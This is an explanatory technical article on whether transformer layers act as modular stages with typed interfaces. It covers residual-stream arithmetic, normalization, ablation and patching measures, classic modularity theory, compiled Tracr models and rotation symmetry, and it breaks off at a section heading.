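# Whether transformer layers form modular stages with typed interfaces

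## How a transformer layer updates the residual stream

A transformer is a kind of neural network for processing sequences, and most current language models are transformers. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it scores every token that could come next. The model represents each token by a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token and adds it to the existing one. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector a layer adds is the layer's update.

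All the layers of a transformer add to the same vector, the residual stream. The layers may still form stages, like an assembly line, with the state at each boundary between stages serving as an interface whose definite format the next stage relies on. Or the stream may be a shared memory, and the state between two layers only a snapshot of work in progress. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read a model's intermediate states, delete some of its layers to save computation, or move layers from one model into another.

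### From a token to next-token scores

The model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, has 36 layers, a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Researchers who study the inside of models often work on much smaller ones. For example, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers.

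The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "bank" is the same whether the text concerns money or rivers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. gpt-oss adds position information later, inside attention, so its residual stream starts as the token vector alone.

Each layer then applies two sublayers in turn, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Only attention moves information from one position to another. It consists of heads that work in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes the standard computation. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product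 of the current token's query with the key of that token and of every earlier one, and divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses the weights to average the values, then multiplies the average by an output matrix to bring it back to the length of the residual stream vector. In "the river burst its bank", a head at the position of "bank" can bring in information from "river" this way. The layer adds the outputs of its heads together.

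The MLP treats every position separately. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the token's vector and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors. The matrix W₁ usually expands the vector to several times its length. The nonlinear function σ might be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and W₂ shrinks the result back to the length of the stream. In gpt-oss each layer has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token. The MLPs hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. As a rough division of labour, Barez and colleagues write that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

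After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row of the matrix. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model has access only to the current token, so at best it can reproduce how often each token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Anything else a transformer predicts from context has to come from the layers' updates.

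### Normalization

The sublayers do not receive the stream as it stands. In gpt-oss, a normalization step comes before each of them: it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) therefore look identical to the sublayer. An older variant, layer normalization, also subtracts the mean of the entries. With normalization included, a layer does the following:

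a = Attention(Norm(h))

m = MLP(Norm(h + a))

new h = h + a + m

This placement is called pre-layer normalization, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes it as prevalent. The sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream, while the stream itself is not rescaled. The original 2017 transformer used post-layer normalization, which computes Norm(h + Attention(h)) and so rescales the stream after every addition. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes another arrangement, used in the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, that normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer without rescaling the stream itself.

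The placement of normalization affects how large the stream becomes. Kim and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through early training. With post-layer normalization, the variance of the states stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. With pre-layer normalization, it came to grow exponentially with depth, and with their third arrangement it grew roughly linearly. As the stream grows, an update of a given size changes its direction less, and only the direction matters after normalization. For example, adding (0, 1) to (3, 4) turns the vector by about six degrees, while adding it to (30, 40) turns it by less than one.

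### The stream as a sum

Let h(l) be the state that enters layer l, with layers numbered from 0, and let gₗ stand for everything the layer computes, normalization, attention and MLP together. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + gₗ(h(l))

Here h(l) has to mean the vectors at all positions up to the current one, since attention draws on the earlier ones. Substituting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives the state after L layers:

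h(L) = h(0) + g₀(h(0)) + g₁(h(1)) + … up to the update of layer L − 1

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all updates. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this formula for image-recognition networks in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, before transformers existed. They contrasted it with a plain network, in which each layer replaces its input and the final output, ignoring nonlinearities, is a product of many matrices applied to the network's original input.

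The sum depends on the old state passing through each layer unchanged. In a 110-layer image classifier, He and colleagues got an error rate of 6.61% with plain addition. When they halved both the old state and the update at every step, the error rose to 12.35%, and when they halved only the old state, training failed. Halving the old state at each of the network's 54 residual units shrinks the input's contribution by a factor of 2⁵⁴.

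In a standard transformer, the change in the residual stream across a layer exactly equals the sum of the layer's attention and MLP outputs, so researchers can use this identity to test their recordings. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) ran this check at 32-bit precision and found a median relative error of about one in ten million. At lower precision, the check fails even when the recordings are correct, because subtracting two large states to get a small difference magnifies rounding error.

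Elhage and colleagues described this sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and most later work takes that description for granted. Each sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What one layer writes stays available to every later layer, and a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices with it, would not change the output.

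Some recent models depart from the plain sum. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, replace the single stream with several parallel ones (DeepSeek, 2026). The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 numbers each, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as its input and distributes its output back over them, while another matrix mixes the streams. Every update therefore passes through the mixing matrices of all later layers before it reaches the output. DeepSeek constrained these matrices to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal.

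### A worked example with two layers

Consider a model with no normalization whose residual stream holds two numbers, (x, y). Its input is a single token with embedding (2, 1). Layer 0 adds max(0, x − y) to y, and layer 1 then adds 3 × max(0, y − 1) to x. The table shows how the state changes in a normal run and in a run with layer 0 removed.

| Step | Normal run: update | Normal run: state | Layer 0 removed: update | Layer 0 removed: state |
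|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (2, 1) | | (2, 1) |
| Layer 0 | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | none | (2, 1) |
| Layer 1 | (3, 0) | (5, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

In the normal run, the formula gives (2, 1) + (0, 1) + (3, 0) = (5, 2). Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the unembedding uses the first number as A's score and the second as B's. Softmax then gives A a probability of 95%.

Removing layer 0 leaves (2, 1), and the probability of A falls to 73%. Layer 1 added 3 only because layer 0 had raised the second number above 1, so without layer 0 it adds nothing. Subtracting only layer 0's term (0, 1) from the sum does not account for this change in layer 1. It gives (5, 1), which would raise the probability of A to 98%.

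### Why the terms are not independent

In real models, too, each term of the sum is the output of a nonlinear function whose input contained all the earlier terms. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* uses this point to argue against researchers who infer too much from the formula. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, the final state does not just shift by v, because every later update changes as well. These changes come mostly from the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and the normalization steps, and partly from attention, which draws on other positions. The note also observes that a network with no residual connections satisfies a formula of the same kind, with a weight of one on the last layer's output and zero on all the others, so the existence of a sum does not by itself show that the parts are separable. The last step is still linear, since each score is a dot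 product with the final normalized state.

Normalization couples the terms even before any neuron applies its nonlinear function. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) splits the input of a single MLP neuron into a sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention outputs and the earlier neurons. Each contribution is divided by the standard deviation of the whole stream vector, so a large update from one layer shrinks what the neuron receives from the others. Elhage et al. and Barez et al. both leave normalization out of their main equations, on the grounds that its fixed part can be folded into the neighbouring matrices and the rest treated as a variable scaling factor. This is reasonable for a single recorded run, where the factor is known, but an experimenter who changes the stream must recompute the factor.

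Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define the dependence between two layers exactly. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, both applied to a starting state h, it is

δ(h) = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

which is the update layer j makes after layer i has written, minus the update it would make if layer i had not. In the worked example δ is (3, 0), the whole of layer 1's update. If δ were zero for every pair, the layers would be independent refinements that happen to run one after another. The architecture allows both extremes and everything between, so only measurement on trained models can settle where they lie.

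Within a single layer, the MLP also depends on attention, because it reads the stream after attention has added its output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to calculate the effect of removing an attention head: keeping the MLP output from the normal run, or recomputing it from the altered stream. The difference between the two results is the interaction between the head and the MLP. In the paper's worked example, keeping the MLP output gives (5, 1) and recomputing it gives (2, 1).

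### Tools for measuring states and layers

Experiments on the residual stream often look for features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's internal states that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects related behaviour. In the simplest case the structure is a direction, and the dot product of the state with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. For instance, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation.

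Researchers intervene on a component to find out what it does. Ablation removes the component or replaces its output with something uninformative, such as its average over many texts. Researchers usually ablate a whole layer by setting its update to zero, so the state passes through unchanged. Patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another text. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another. If patching one state from the second run into the first changes the first answer to "Rome", that state carried the information that determined which of the two answers the model gave.

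KL divergence and perplexity measure the damage an intervention does. KL divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. It is the average of log(old probability / new probability) over all possible next tokens, weighted by the old probabilities, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens. In the worked example, removing layer 0 causes a KL divergence of about 0.17 and, if the text continues with A, raises perplexity from 1.05 to 1.37. Kim and Lim report the rise in perplexity as a ratio, which is 1.3 here.

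Other measures compare states without intervening. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 0.92 between the states after layer 0 and layer 1 in the example. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers over a collection of tokens. It measures how far tokens with similar states in one layer also have similar states in the other. Because it uses only these relations, rotating either layer's space does not change it. High similarity does not show that the model uses two states in the same way. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studied a model with four parallel residual streams, ablated them in pairs and then restored one stream of the pair. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly high CKA, yet restoring stream 3 undid 15.86% more of the damage, measured by KL divergence, than restoring stream 1.

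## What counts as a stage, a module and a typed interface

A stage is a run of consecutive layers that does one kind of work and differs measurably from the runs before and after it. A module is a part whose internal workings can change without harming the rest, as long as its inputs and outputs keep their agreed form. That agreed form is the interface, and it is typed if there are rules about what may cross it. Engineered systems often have all three, but a stage need not be a module or have a typed interface. If the middle layers of a model have states that resemble each other and differ from those around them, they may well be a stage, but this doesn't show that they could be replaced without harming the rest of the model.

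### Stages that are poor modules

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small program that makes an index. The program takes a list of lines and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. From "red river valley" it makes "river valley red" and "valley red river" as well as the original.

One design divides the program by processing step. An input part stores the lines in memory, with four characters in each machine word. A shifting part lists where each rotation begins, an alphabetizing part sorts this list, and an output part prints it. In the other design, a line storage module hides the memory layout from the rest of the program, which gets characters through function calls, such as one that returns the third character of the second word of line 5.

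If a programmer decides to store one character per machine word instead of four, a program with one module for each processing step has to change in every module, because they all use the stored lines directly. If a single module handles line storage, only that module has to change. Parnas used the term information hiding for this way of dividing a program, in which each module hides one design decision from the others. He concluded that it is almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart when dividing a program into modules, since the decisions most likely to change usually affect several steps.

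The steps in the flowchart design are still modules in a weak sense. A programmer could replace the sorting method, provided the new one produced the same table. But the agreed form includes the layout of all the shared storage, so programmers can change little. If the agreed form included every number a part produces, any part of any system would count as a module. A claim of modularity therefore means little until someone specifies the agreed form. Parnas found that his own preferred design also fixed too much, though less severely. It specified the order of the rotations, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

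He also noted that the two designs could result in identical machine code, in which case they would differ only in the descriptions that programmers use to understand and change the program. A trained transformer has weights but no such description, so researchers have to change some of its layers and measure the effect on the rest to find out whether those layers form a module.

Modularity can also be a matter of degree. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees and another has two at 50 and 70. After a few hours the rooms are at about 20 and 60 degrees, and after several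 days the whole building is at 40. In a matrix of heat-flow rates between cubicles, the large entries form blocks, one for each room, and the entries outside the blocks are small or zero.

Simon concluded that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. For example, once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to measure it.

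The dependence δ that Kim and Lim defined between pairs of layers could fill a similar matrix for a transformer. Small entries outside the blocks would show that groups of layers work almost independently. They are the wrong test for an assembly line, where each step depends heavily on the result of the one before. Aggregate dependence applies better to transformers. Later layers may depend strongly on an earlier group and still use only a few quantities from it, just as the rest of the building depends only on a room's average temperature. The analogy ends there, because heat flows in both directions over time, while a transformer's layers run once and in order.

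### Shape types and content types

In programming, a type determines what a piece of data can be used for. *On Understanding Types, Data Abstraction, and Polymorphism* (Cardelli and Wegner, 1985) starts from raw computer memory, where characters, numbers and instructions are all strings of bits. The paper calls this memory untyped, meaning it has only one type, the memory word. Whether a word stands for a letter or a number depends on how a program interprets it. A type system prevents mistakes such as using an ordinary integer as a memory address.

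*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, defines a layer as a function from a sequence of vectors of length d to an equally long sequence of vectors of length d. Every boundary between layers therefore has the same shape type, so a program could pass the output of layer 3 to layer 30 without raising an error.

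A content type also specifies which variables the state holds, where they are and how they are encoded. Yang and colleagues list several codes for true and false, such as 1 and 0 or +1 and −1. Suppose a layer computes "not" as 1 − x. This is correct if the previous layer used 1 and 0. If the previous layer used +1 and −1, the results are 0 and 2, and neither is a truth value in that code, even though the state has the right shape.

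Layer normalization can also disturb a code. If a state consists of four truth values coded as 1 and 0, normalization turns "true" into 1.73 when only one of the four is true, and into 1 when two are. Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving each truth value a pair of opposite numbers, (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so that the mean and variance never change. They found no code that suits every operation and suggest converting between codes where necessary.

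Programming languages can make the way a value is encoded irrelevant to the rest of a program. In *The Girard-Reynolds Isomorphism*, Wadler quotes a fable by the computer scientist John Reynolds about two professors who teach complex numbers. Descartes defines a complex number as a pair of coordinates, while Bessel defines it as a length and an angle, so the pair (3, 4) has magnitude 5 by Descartes's definition and 3 by Bessel's. After the first class, the registrar accidentally swaps their students. Neither professor ever says anything false by the other's definition, because after defining the basics they talk only about operations like adding and multiplying, never about the pairs themselves.

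This property is called representation independence. In an example from *Representation Independence and Data Abstraction* (1986), a program that uses a stack should depend only on what happens when it adds or removes an item, not on how the computer stores the stack. Liskov (1987), in *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy*, makes the same point about integers, whose users need not know how the machine encodes negative numbers. A transformer has no set of operations that hides the encoding from later computations in this way. Each layer's matrices multiply the activations directly, so they have to fit the encoding, and the content type has to include it.

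### Four tests

An ideal typed interface between stages would meet four conditions: its format is the same for every input, later stages rely only on the content it declares, earlier material is hidden from them, and a stage can be replaced by another with the same output. A transformer might meet only some of these conditions.

**Fixed format.** Each variable should have the same location and code whatever the input. To test this, a researcher could use only news articles to find a direction in the state that shows, for example, whether the current noun is plural, and then try it at the same boundary on fiction and legal texts. Evidence for a fixed format would be that the direction gives accurate readings on all of them and that moving the state along it has the same effect on the model's predictions. Accurate readings alone are weaker evidence, because the later layers may not use the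 direction. Needing a different direction for each kind of text would be evidence against a fixed format.

**Reliance on declared content.** Let P be a matrix that keeps the declared part of a state h and removes everything else. The researcher takes the state h′ from a run on another text of the same length and constructs

Ph + (h′ − Ph′)

at every position. This patched state has the declared content of the original and the remainder of the other text. If the later layers produce nearly the same predictions as before, with a KL divergence near zero, they rely only on the declared content. A large divergence counts against it, although part of the damage may come from a combination that never occurs in normal runs, or from a change in the scale of the normalized state. The declaration also has to be small. If P keeps the entire state, the test always succeeds.

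**Encapsulation** requires that later parts of the model be unable to use a stage's inputs or intermediate results. If researchers can recover this material from the state after the stage, that is evidence against encapsulation, and if they cannot, that is evidence for it. Stronger evidence against it would come from changing an intermediate result while holding the declared output fixed, and finding that the updates of later layers also change, since this would show that those layers were using the result. Encapsulation requires more than later layers relying only on declared content, because they may ignore the original tokens while still being able to use them.

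In a **substitution** test, researchers replace a run of layers with a different part that produces the same declared output, possibly from another network, leaving the other layers unchanged. The replacement should differ from the original in the rest of the state, because a part that reproduced every number would pass trivially. The layers pass if perplexity stays close to its original value and fail if it rises sharply.

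Substitution sometimes works only after researchers train a linear adapter to join the two parts. This suggests that the parts represent the same variables but encode them differently. Yang and colleagues prove that a linear map placed before or after an attention or MLP sublayer can be merged into the sublayer's matrices. An engineer could therefore adapt a sublayer to a different linear code by changing the sublayer's weights, without adding a component.

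### A compiler and a blackboard

A compiler translates a program into machine code through intermediate representations. A typical compiler has a syntax recognizer, which turns the program's text into a tree, and a code generator, which turns the tree into instructions. For "a + b × c", the tree has "+" at the top, with "a" on one side and the product of b and c on the other. The recognizer builds every tree by the same rules, and the code generator receives only the tree. A programmer can rewrite the recognizer freely, as long as it builds the same trees. This arrangement passes all four tests.

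Even so, Parnas would have divided a compiler at different points. He and his colleagues built a translator whose modules hid details such as how it stored its registers and how it searched. This division worked equally well for a compiler and for several kinds of interpreter, which run a program without first translating all of it. He said a division based on the usual processing steps would not have suited them all equally well. A part that passes the four tests can be replaced behind its current interface, but that interface may still be poorly chosen.

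At the other extreme is a group solving a problem at a blackboard. Anyone can read, add or erase lines at any time. The board has no fixed format unless the group agrees on conventions. They might agree to write known quantities in the left column, in metres, which gives that column a content type. But this convention does not divide the work into stages or hide anything. A newcomer can replace someone only by following the same conventions and writing down whatever the others relied on, including rough working.

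The residual stream is much like the blackboard, except that people at a blackboard take turns freely, while the layers write once each, in a fixed order.

### A transformer compiled from a program

Researchers have built some transformers from programs, so the content type of these models is known. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token. Elementwise operations, which treat each position separately, correspond to MLPs. To combine positions, a program uses a selector to specify which positions each position draws on, then averages the values at those positions. These two steps correspond to an attention head. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they did not produce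 the weights.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that does. It first translates the program into an intermediate language with labelled vector coordinates, and then into the weights of a transformer without normalization. One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = 1 where the token is "x", otherwise 0

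frac_prevs = the average of is_x over the current and all earlier positions

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, including the token's identity, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The program needs one MLP followed by one attention head, but the model alternates attention and MLP sublayers, starting with attention, so it has four sublayers, and the first and last do nothing. The table shows three coordinates for the input "x a c x", omitting the start-of-sequence marker.

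| State after | Input coordinate for "x" | is_x | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 (no effect) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 (no effect) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The compiler fixes the format by reserving separate coordinates for each variable throughout the network. Any other MLP that wrote the same values to is_x could replace MLP 1. Attention 2 averages is_x, but it chooses which tokens to average from their positions, which come straight from the embedding. Whether it relies only on declared content therefore depends on what is declared. If MLP 1 is a stage and is_x is its only declared output, Attention 2 bypasses that stage when it reads the positions.

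Encapsulation fails because the input coordinate for "x" is still present after MLP 1 and holds the same values as is_x. Attention 2 could average that coordinate instead of is_x, and the model would give the same answers without MLP 1.

In a sorting program by Lindner and colleagues, data bypasses the first step more obviously. For the input 3, 1, 2, the first attention sublayer and MLP count how many numbers are smaller than each one. The counts are 2, 0 and 1, and they give each number's place in the sorted list. The second attention sublayer then moves the numbers to those places, which requires the original numbers as well as the counts.

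According to Yang and colleagues, this pattern is typical of transformers that theorists construct by hand when they don't need to save dimensions. They compare such a transformer to a straight-line program, which has no loops or branches and runs each line once. Each layer sets one or more coordinates that were previously zero. Those coordinates then stay fixed, and every later layer can use them. The model has a complete content type at every boundary, but everything computed so far crosses the boundary, not just the output of one stage.

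The layers of a compiled model need not be stages either. Weiss and colleagues place an attention operation in a layer after all its inputs, and an elementwise operation in the earliest layer where its inputs are available. An operation's position therefore depends on its inputs, regardless of its purpose. One of their programs, which checks whether round and curly brackets balance, compiles to two layers. The running counts for both kinds of bracket depend only on the input, so the same layer can compute them, even though a programmer could change one count without changing the other.

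Yang and colleagues give a more general construction for transformers without normalization. They place two networks in separate halves of a wider stream, so that neither affects the other. With multi-head attention, each layer of the combined model could contain one layer from each network. The two networks would then be modules but not stages.

A designer can add encapsulation. Since x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), an MLP can output exactly −x and so remove its input from the residual stream. Yang and colleagues use this to make a sublayer replace its input instead of adding to it. Normalization makes this cancellation harder, because the MLP receives a rescaled copy of x and would have to undo the scaling.

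### From compiled models to trained ones

Compiled models show what transformer weights can express, which may be quite different from what training produces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that models compiled with Tracr often have more layers than they need and a much wider residual stream than real transformers usually have. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a transformer won't necessarily learn a RASP program easily just because the program is short, since a large, randomly initialized model probably mixes many computations at first. Other researchers have trained models under constraints that keep them readable as programs.

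Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on tasks for which they had written programs. Models of the size the program required mostly reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but their attention patterns matched the program's only in some cases. The program for reversing a sequence needs two layers, and average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when the researchers removed one. The trained model's second layer attended to the opposite end of the sequence, as in the program, but its first layer seemed to compute the length differently. The sorting program also needs two layers, yet one-layer models averaged 99.0% accuracy. They apparently counted how often each token occurred, which is enough for sorting when there are only a few possible tokens.

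Even a little training can change a compiled model's content type. Lindner and colleagues compressed their models by training only one matrix, which maps the wide stream to a narrower one. The model that computes the fraction of "x" worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the directions for is_x and for the input token "x" partly overlapped, and the model no longer represented the unneeded letters.

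The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. The compiled model represented each target position by a 1 in one of several coordinates. The compressed model seemed to use a single number instead, even though training penalized every departure from the compiled model's layer outputs. A researcher who relied on the compiler's labels would have misread the compressed model's state, even though the variable and the answer were the same.

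## What the standard architecture fixes between layers

A model trained on text has none of the labels a compiler supplies, but its equations still constrain what passes between layers, whatever weights training produces. Each layer adds an update to the state, and the update must be the same length as the state, so the shape type is the same at every boundary. If each layer replaced its input instead, the width could change from one layer to the next.

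### A complete cut at every boundary

The layers after a boundary depend on the text only through the states at that boundary. If h(l) stands for the states at all positions, the remaining layers and the unembedding form one fixed function F, and

logits = F(h(l))

The equation does not include the tokens, or the attention weights and neuron activations of earlier layers. If two texts of the same length produced identical states after layer 10, the model would make identical predictions for both, however differently the earlier layers had processed them. In graph theory terms, the states at a boundary are a cut, because every path from the input to the output passes through them.

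A cut between two layers has to include the states at every position, because attention in later layers uses the states of earlier tokens. The states at the cut determine the keys and values in every later layer, since each layer computes its keys and values from the states that enter it. Software that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but those stored for layers after the cut add no information beyond the states at the cut.

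Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the states at the boundary between them, so a patching experiment that copies the states at all positions from one run into another at a single boundary will always reproduce the first run's predictions. An experiment can show where the model keeps a particular piece of information only if it copies part of the state, such as one position or one direction.

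Even a complete cut between layers can carry a lot of information. Identifying one of gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens takes 18 bits, while a state of 2,880 numbers takes 46,080 bits at 16 bits each. A state therefore has ample room for both the original token and the results of later computation, although they become harder to separate as more information is added to the stream.

### Persistence and erasure

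Each layer has a skip path that carries its input around attention and the MLP. Stages are therefore not encapsulated by default, because a stage's inputs and intermediate results pass to the next stage along with its output unless later updates cancel them.

Later layers receive only the total, though, not a list of its terms. In the two-layer example, the final state (5, 2) is the sum of (2, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0), but a token whose embedding was (5, 2) would look the same. Layers can process the terms separately only if the terms occupy different directions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free. But they also expected crowding, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as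 dimensions have written to the stream.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that some components free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. It cites as evidence MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and reverse part of its state. It adds that these components might delete information only under certain conditions.

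Layers can delete stored information even with normalization. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP can remove a stored vector of length one, and that a parallel write can put a new value in its place. It also proves that a layer can undo an earlier layer's update by repeating the same computation with the sign reversed. This second method works only if the earlier layer's input is still in the stream, so any later layer with access to that input could recompute the deleted result.

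Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed erasure in a trained model with four layers and a stream of 512 numbers. To measure how much of a component's output b remained in a state a, they used the projection ratio

a · b / ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The ratio is about 1 when the output is fully present and about 0 when it is gone. They followed the output of one attention head in layer 0 over 300 samples of text. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output.

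The researchers then subtracted the first head's output from the state that the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that most of the erasure was a response to that output.

This erasure can mislead researchers who use direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate its effect on the prediction. For a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the method indicated that the layer-0 head favoured "bottom" over "top". It gave the same result when the researchers fed the head unrelated text. The head always wrote something resembling "bottom", and later heads removed most of it. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their result shows that training can produce erasure but not how common it is.

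### One coordinate system for the whole stack

The proof that rotating the whole stream and its matrices leaves the output unchanged is short for root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm), the kind gpt-oss uses, if one leaves out its learned factors for the moment. Let Q be a matrix that rotates vectors without changing their lengths. The root mean square (rms) of a vector's entries depends only on the vector's length, so it is the same for h and Qh, and

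RMSNorm(Qh) = Qh / rms(Qh) = Qh / rms(h) = Q RMSNorm(h)

An engineer can rotate the whole model by multiplying every embedding and every output matrix by Q, which rotates everything the model adds to the stream. The engineer then replaces each matrix W that takes its input from the stream, including the unembedding, with WQᵀ. Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so all queries, keys, values, neuron activations and logits stay the same.

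For example, let the state be (3, 4), and let Q be a quarter turn, which maps (x, y) to (−y, x). The MLP has a single ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output weights (0, 2).

| Quantity | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| State | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Normalized state | (0.85, 1.13) | (−1.13, 0.85) |
| Neuron's input weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Neuron's activation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
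| Neuron's output weights | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Update | (0, 1.70) | (−1.70, 0) |
| New state | (3, 5.70) | (−5.70, 3) |

The activation is the same in both models, and the rotated model's new state is the original's new state after a quarter turn. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the unembedding.

The learned factors, or gains, multiply each coordinate separately, which does not commute with most rotations. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) remove the gains by folding them into the next matrices. A gain of 2 on the first coordinate has the same effect as doubling every weight that multiplies that coordinate in the next matrix. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) show that layer normalization can be reduced to RMSNorm. They adjust the embeddings and output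 matrices so that every vector entering the stream has a mean of zero, so layer normalization has no mean to subtract.

Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay where they are, and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the only rotations or reflections still allowed are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The quarter turn is allowed and only requires swapping the two gains. A 45-degree turn is ruled out because it would mix coordinates with different gains. Under layer normalization, all signs must flip together. Sweeney applied random changes of the permitted kind to seven transformers, and their outputs changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses layer normalization, changed its outputs by 105.8.

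The skip path requires Q to be the same at every boundary. If the update in the example is rotated by a quarter turn but the old state is not, the sum is (3, 4) + (−1.70, 0) = (1.30, 4), which is neither the original new state nor a quarter turn of it. Without a skip path, the update would be the whole new state, and each boundary could have its own rotation because the next layer's input matrices could undo it.

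The same constraint applies when matching the coordinates of separately trained transformers. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) concludes that the same reordering must be used for all the weights connected to the residual stream, which leaves fewer ways to match two models. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) allows different reorderings at different layers, but has to change the skip path so that the two terms of each addition have matching coordinates.

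Skip connections give all layers of a transformer the same coordinate system, although the choice of system is arbitrary. If layer 3 adds a vector v and no later layer alters it, layer 30 receives v in the same direction. Researchers can therefore meaningfully compare directions at two layer boundaries. Without skip connections, the comparison would depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation at each boundary.

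### Different rotations at different depths

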